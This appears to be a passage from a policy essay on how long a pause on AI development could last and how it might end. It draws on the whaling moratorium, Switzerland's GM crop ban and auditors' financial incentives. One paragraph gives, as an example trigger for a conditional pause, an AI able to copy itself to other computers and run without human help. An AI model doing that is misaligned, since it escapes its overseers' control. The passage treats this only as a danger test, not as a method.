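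| **Human cloning and germline editing** | Stayed | Dozens of countries still prohibit them, mostly under laws that never had an end date |

Two of the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed within three years, and the later treaty was a new agreement. Germany had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002 and loosened it only in late 2010, so the 2011 halt returned the country to a policy with long-standing supporters.

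The gain-of-function case supports Barnett more now than when he wrote. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that the new pause would last until the government had a safer policy. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that policy, which bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. But the policy applies only to federal money, and a later president could withdraw it.

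### Two pauses with reviews

The moratorium on commercial whaling is a closer precedent for an AI pause because the governments that adopted it also agreed when to reconsider it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The same clause, printed in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, committed members to a scientific assessment by 1990 and to considering other limits.

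IWC's *The 'moratorium'* reports that the commission's scientists then spent more than eight years developing a safe way to set catch limits, which the member governments accepted. But the governments had also agreed that an inspection scheme must come first, and from 1994 they argued over observers, ship tracking, DNA records and who would pay. In 2005 Japan proposed rules that would have lifted the moratorium. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes but got 23, with 29 against, and a year later the talks reached an impasse.

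Some governments objected to whaling itself, so evidence that whale stocks could sustain it would not persuade them to allow it. The moratorium on commercial whaling is still in force, but Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. If a joint AI pause never ended, the countries it most needed to restrain could likewise leave.

Switzerland's moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops has lasted despite always having an expiry date. Voters approved it in 2005 for five years. One argument for it was that it would allow time to develop the science, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. In 2012 a national research programme reported that GM plants harmed neither health nor the environment. Parliament had already extended the moratorium once by then and has extended it four more times since, most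 recently to the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. When Parliament extended the ban to 2021, it also rejected a government plan to let farmers grow GM crops in certain zones afterwards, Swissinfo reported.

America's ban on semi-automatic rifles lapsed on its expiry date although most people wanted to keep it. In Switzerland, both farmers and the public supported the moratorium on genetic engineering. Only a quarter of consumers were willing to buy GM food, and the lower house approved the latest extension by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. An expiry date therefore doesn't guarantee that a pause will end, but it does mean that the pause continues only if a majority keeps voting to extend it.

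### Enforcement gets harder with time

Barnett also expected a long pause to need increasingly harsh enforcement, because training AI keeps getting cheaper. The price of computing has roughly halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, hardware progress alone would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. Better training methods would shorten that. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If both trends applied to advanced AI, together they would cancel the elevenfold increase in about two years.

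He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. One critic replied that governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. Governments could restrict chip improvements and some kinds of research, which would slow the fall in costs without requiring them to watch everyone. But a government that gave up on enforcement might still leave the law in place. The law would then hold back developers who obeyed it while others went ahead, and the pause would be ineffective but still hard to repeal.

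### When defenders gain from delay

Swiss farmers supported the GM moratorium partly for commercial reasons, which safety studies could not resolve. In Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn't ready for GM plants*, Bernard Nicod of the Swiss Farmers' Association asked for more research into environmental risks, but he also said that Swiss produce sells because of how it is grown and that farmers would lose money if their crops became like everyone else's. A software company that depended on existing AI models could similarly shift from arguing that new models were dangerous to arguing that they would ruin its business.

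A New Hampshire contractor with a narrower interest, Gordon-Darby, sued to keep yearly car inspections after the state abolished them in June 2025. Its subsidiary ran the testing system and earned a fee for every test. The company expected to lose at least $4.1 million in fees in 2026, according to NH Journal's *Judge throws wrench in inspection repeal, NHGOP hits the gas*.

In 2026, a federal judge blocked New Hampshire's repeal of its vehicle inspection program days before it took effect (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Gordon-Darby Holdings, Inc. v. NH Department of Safety, Commissioner et al*, 2026). Everyone in the case agreed that federal clean air law still required an inspection program. An appeals court suspended the judge's order three months later, and Gordon-Darby dropped the case while planning another (Climate Litigation Database, *Gordon-Darby Holdings,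 Inc. v. NH Department of Safety, Commissioner*). In August, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting the state end the inspections (Guillén, *EPA proposes letting New Hampshire end tailpipe inspections*, 2026). The lawsuit may have been good for the air, but Gordon-Darby would have had the same financial reason to sue if the tests had achieved nothing.

An auditor's financial interests could diverge from the public's. If a firm earns F a year during a pause and G a year afterwards, it loses F − G for every year the pause is shortened. If F is $5 million, G is zero and the pause has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, the pause will last ten years on average and the firm will earn an average of $50 million. A discovery that doubled the chance to 20 percent would halve both averages, costing the firm $25 million. An honest firm might still publish the discovery, but the regulator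 would be relying on its honesty.

The difference F − G is also the firm's only financial reason to defend the pause. If auditing new models paid just as well, the firm would have no financial reason to prolong or protect the pause, and if it paid better, the firm would want the pause to end.

### Who would write the terms

Barnett feared that other interests would take over a pause after it began. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Leicht argued that these interests would shape it from the start. People who worry mainly about catastrophe are too few to pass a pause, so they would need allies who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. These allies have more voters and bigger lobbies. Leicht expects that drafters forced to compromise would keep measures that visibly hurt technology companies and might drop limits on what developers do internally.

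Timing would make this worse. Sponsors would want a victory before the next presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer to negotiate than a domestic bill. Leicht therefore expects Congress to pass an American pause first and leave an international agreement for later. Investors, researchers and computing power would then move to countries without a pause, beyond the influence of American voters. On this view, a partial pause is worse than none. Leicht accepts that a similar coalition resisted a federal override of state AI laws, but thinks people agree more easily on stopping a bill than on writing one.

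Supporters of a pause reply that this would require safety advocates to have an oddly precise amount of influence, enough to make a pause popular but too little to affect its terms. They expect Congress to pass something so drastic only if many people, including legislators, have come to fear the technology itself. They also expect national security officials to oppose a pause that binds only the United States, and the president to veto it or seek an international one. They argue that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so people who worry about catastrophe should try to steer it.

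The point about security officials is the weakest part of this reply. It assumes they could delay a popular law for the years a treaty might take, yet would not use the same influence to defeat it. The argument about steering is stronger, because staying out of the coalition would leave the drafting to everyone else.

The bills introduced so far give each side some support. The data centre moratorium would depend on workers' gains, electricity prices and the environment as well as safety, much as Leicht predicted. But it would also restrict exports of AI chips, and the later bill from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development itself. Neither bill is a strong test of Leicht's argument, because sponsors don't have to compromise until they need centrist votes.

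If Leicht and Barnett are both right, a pause could restrict too little and still be too hard to lift. Developers could train dangerous systems in the data centres they already had, while towns and unions kept the ban on new data centres in place long after researchers had solved the safety problem.

### Binding later majorities

Voters in 2035 may want stronger AI systems, and they could fairly ask why a coalition from 2027 should be able to obstruct them. Legal scholars call this problem entrenchment. Congress cannot forbid a later Congress to repeal an ordinary law, but permanent funding and people paid to defend the pause make the repeal vote harder to win.

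Thomas Jefferson objected to this kind of obstruction in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He thought every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. He did not think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute, because factions, bribery and the many checks on legislation make repeal much harder in practice than letting a law lapse. Madison answered that later generations benefit from what earlier ones build, and that regular expiry would make every right that depended on a law insecure and cause violent struggles over renewal.

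*Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, defends even laws that formally restrict repeal, partly because legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), by Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, points out that politicians also entrench policies by strengthening the groups that support them, which courts usually tolerate. This comparison can be used to defend building a constituency as ordinary politics, or to argue that ordinary politics deserves more suspicion than it gets.

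The case for protecting an AI pause from repeal is that a later majority can end a pause but may be unable to undo the release of a system that nobody can control. If the public is paying little attention to AI, a vote to resume development might also reflect the developers' lobbying more than public opinion. The case against is that later voters will know more about AI than the people who passed the pause, and that a pause could also cause irreversible harm if patients die waiting for treatments that AI would have helped develop.

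These arguments justify some protections better than others. Requiring officials to publish their evidence and Congress to vote openly helps a later majority judge the pause. Paying a group mainly so that it will resist repeal is harder to justify, since it gives the group influence whether or not its arguments are good. The Swiss moratorium needed a fresh majority for each extension. The whaling moratorium is harder to defend on democratic grounds because a little over a quarter of the votes can preserve it, though in 2005 Japan, which opposed it, did not have even half the votes.

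### Stopping only for a stated danger

Some AI safety researchers would prefer a conditional pause, which begins when tests find a particular danger. A law might apply, for example, once an AI system could reliably complete most of the tasks needed to copy itself to other computers and run there without human help. The developer would have to stop making its systems more capable until it showed that it could prevent the resulting harm. More people might accept such a law, because it would take nothing away until the danger appeared. Researchers could also study more powerful systems before the halt.

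A conditional pause could also fill a gap in Leicht's plan. Leicht would start with reporting rules and whistleblower protections, then build a market for independent testing, and then choose targeted measures to fix the problems the testing revealed. Pause supporters ask what would happen if the tests showed that a system was too dangerous to develop further, and a conditional pause would settle that in advance.

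A pause that took effect only when a system failed certain tests would give up much of the early support that helps a law survive. Until a system failed, few people would earn a living from the halt or have experienced it. By then the developer might have spent billions of dollars on the system, and it would dispute the result. Officials would have to impose a new loss each time a system failed, perhaps years after the public had stopped paying attention, or they could avoid the conflict by making the tests easier to pass.

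A conditional pause could still be impossible to lift if the law demanded proof of safety. Legislators would do better to specify what evidence would be enough to lift it. If nobody can write that standard yet, legislators would have to let a regulator write it later, which would give developers another decision to influence.

### Paying for a safe ending

The auditor's incentives conflict because it loses the same income however the pause ends. Congress could instead promise that monitoring firms would keep their fees, for checking newly permitted systems, if an independent body certified that the conditions for lifting the pause had been met. If Congress ended the pause without that finding, the contracts would stop. In the earlier example, the firm would have no reason to delay a certified ending, since it would still get $5 million a year, but it would have a strong reason to fight an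 early repeal that left it with nothing.

These defenders would be less dependable than firms that profit only from the pause. They would not object if the certifying body gave in to pressure, because their fees would continue. A Congress that wanted to end the pause early could also keep them quiet by offering equally well-paid work under a weaker law. A bonus for certifying a system as safe would be worse, since it would reward firms for reaching the conclusion developers wanted.

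### Giving a review some force

The whaling and Swiss cases suggest that a scientific review changes little if politicians can ignore it. People may also reject the reviewers. GMWatch's *Swiss study concluding low risk from GMOs is based on industry data* (2012) carried complaints that the Swiss programme had relied on the industry's figures. An AI review would face similar suspicion, because many people who understand the most advanced systems have worked for a developer, own shares in one or have campaigned about the risks.

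Five times between 1988 and 2005, an independent commission drew up a list of US military bases to close. Each list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, which it never did. A pause could end the same way, if a commission found that developers had met the conditions for lifting it and Congress did not object within 90 days. But delay in Congress would then favour the developers, who would need to win over only a few commissioners.

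Congress could instead guarantee itself a prompt vote on the commission's finding that no committee could block, and keep the pause in force unless both chambers voted to lift it. The pause would lose less durability this way, because developers would still have to win a public vote. But legislators could still keep rejecting good evidence, as Swiss legislators arguably have since 2012.
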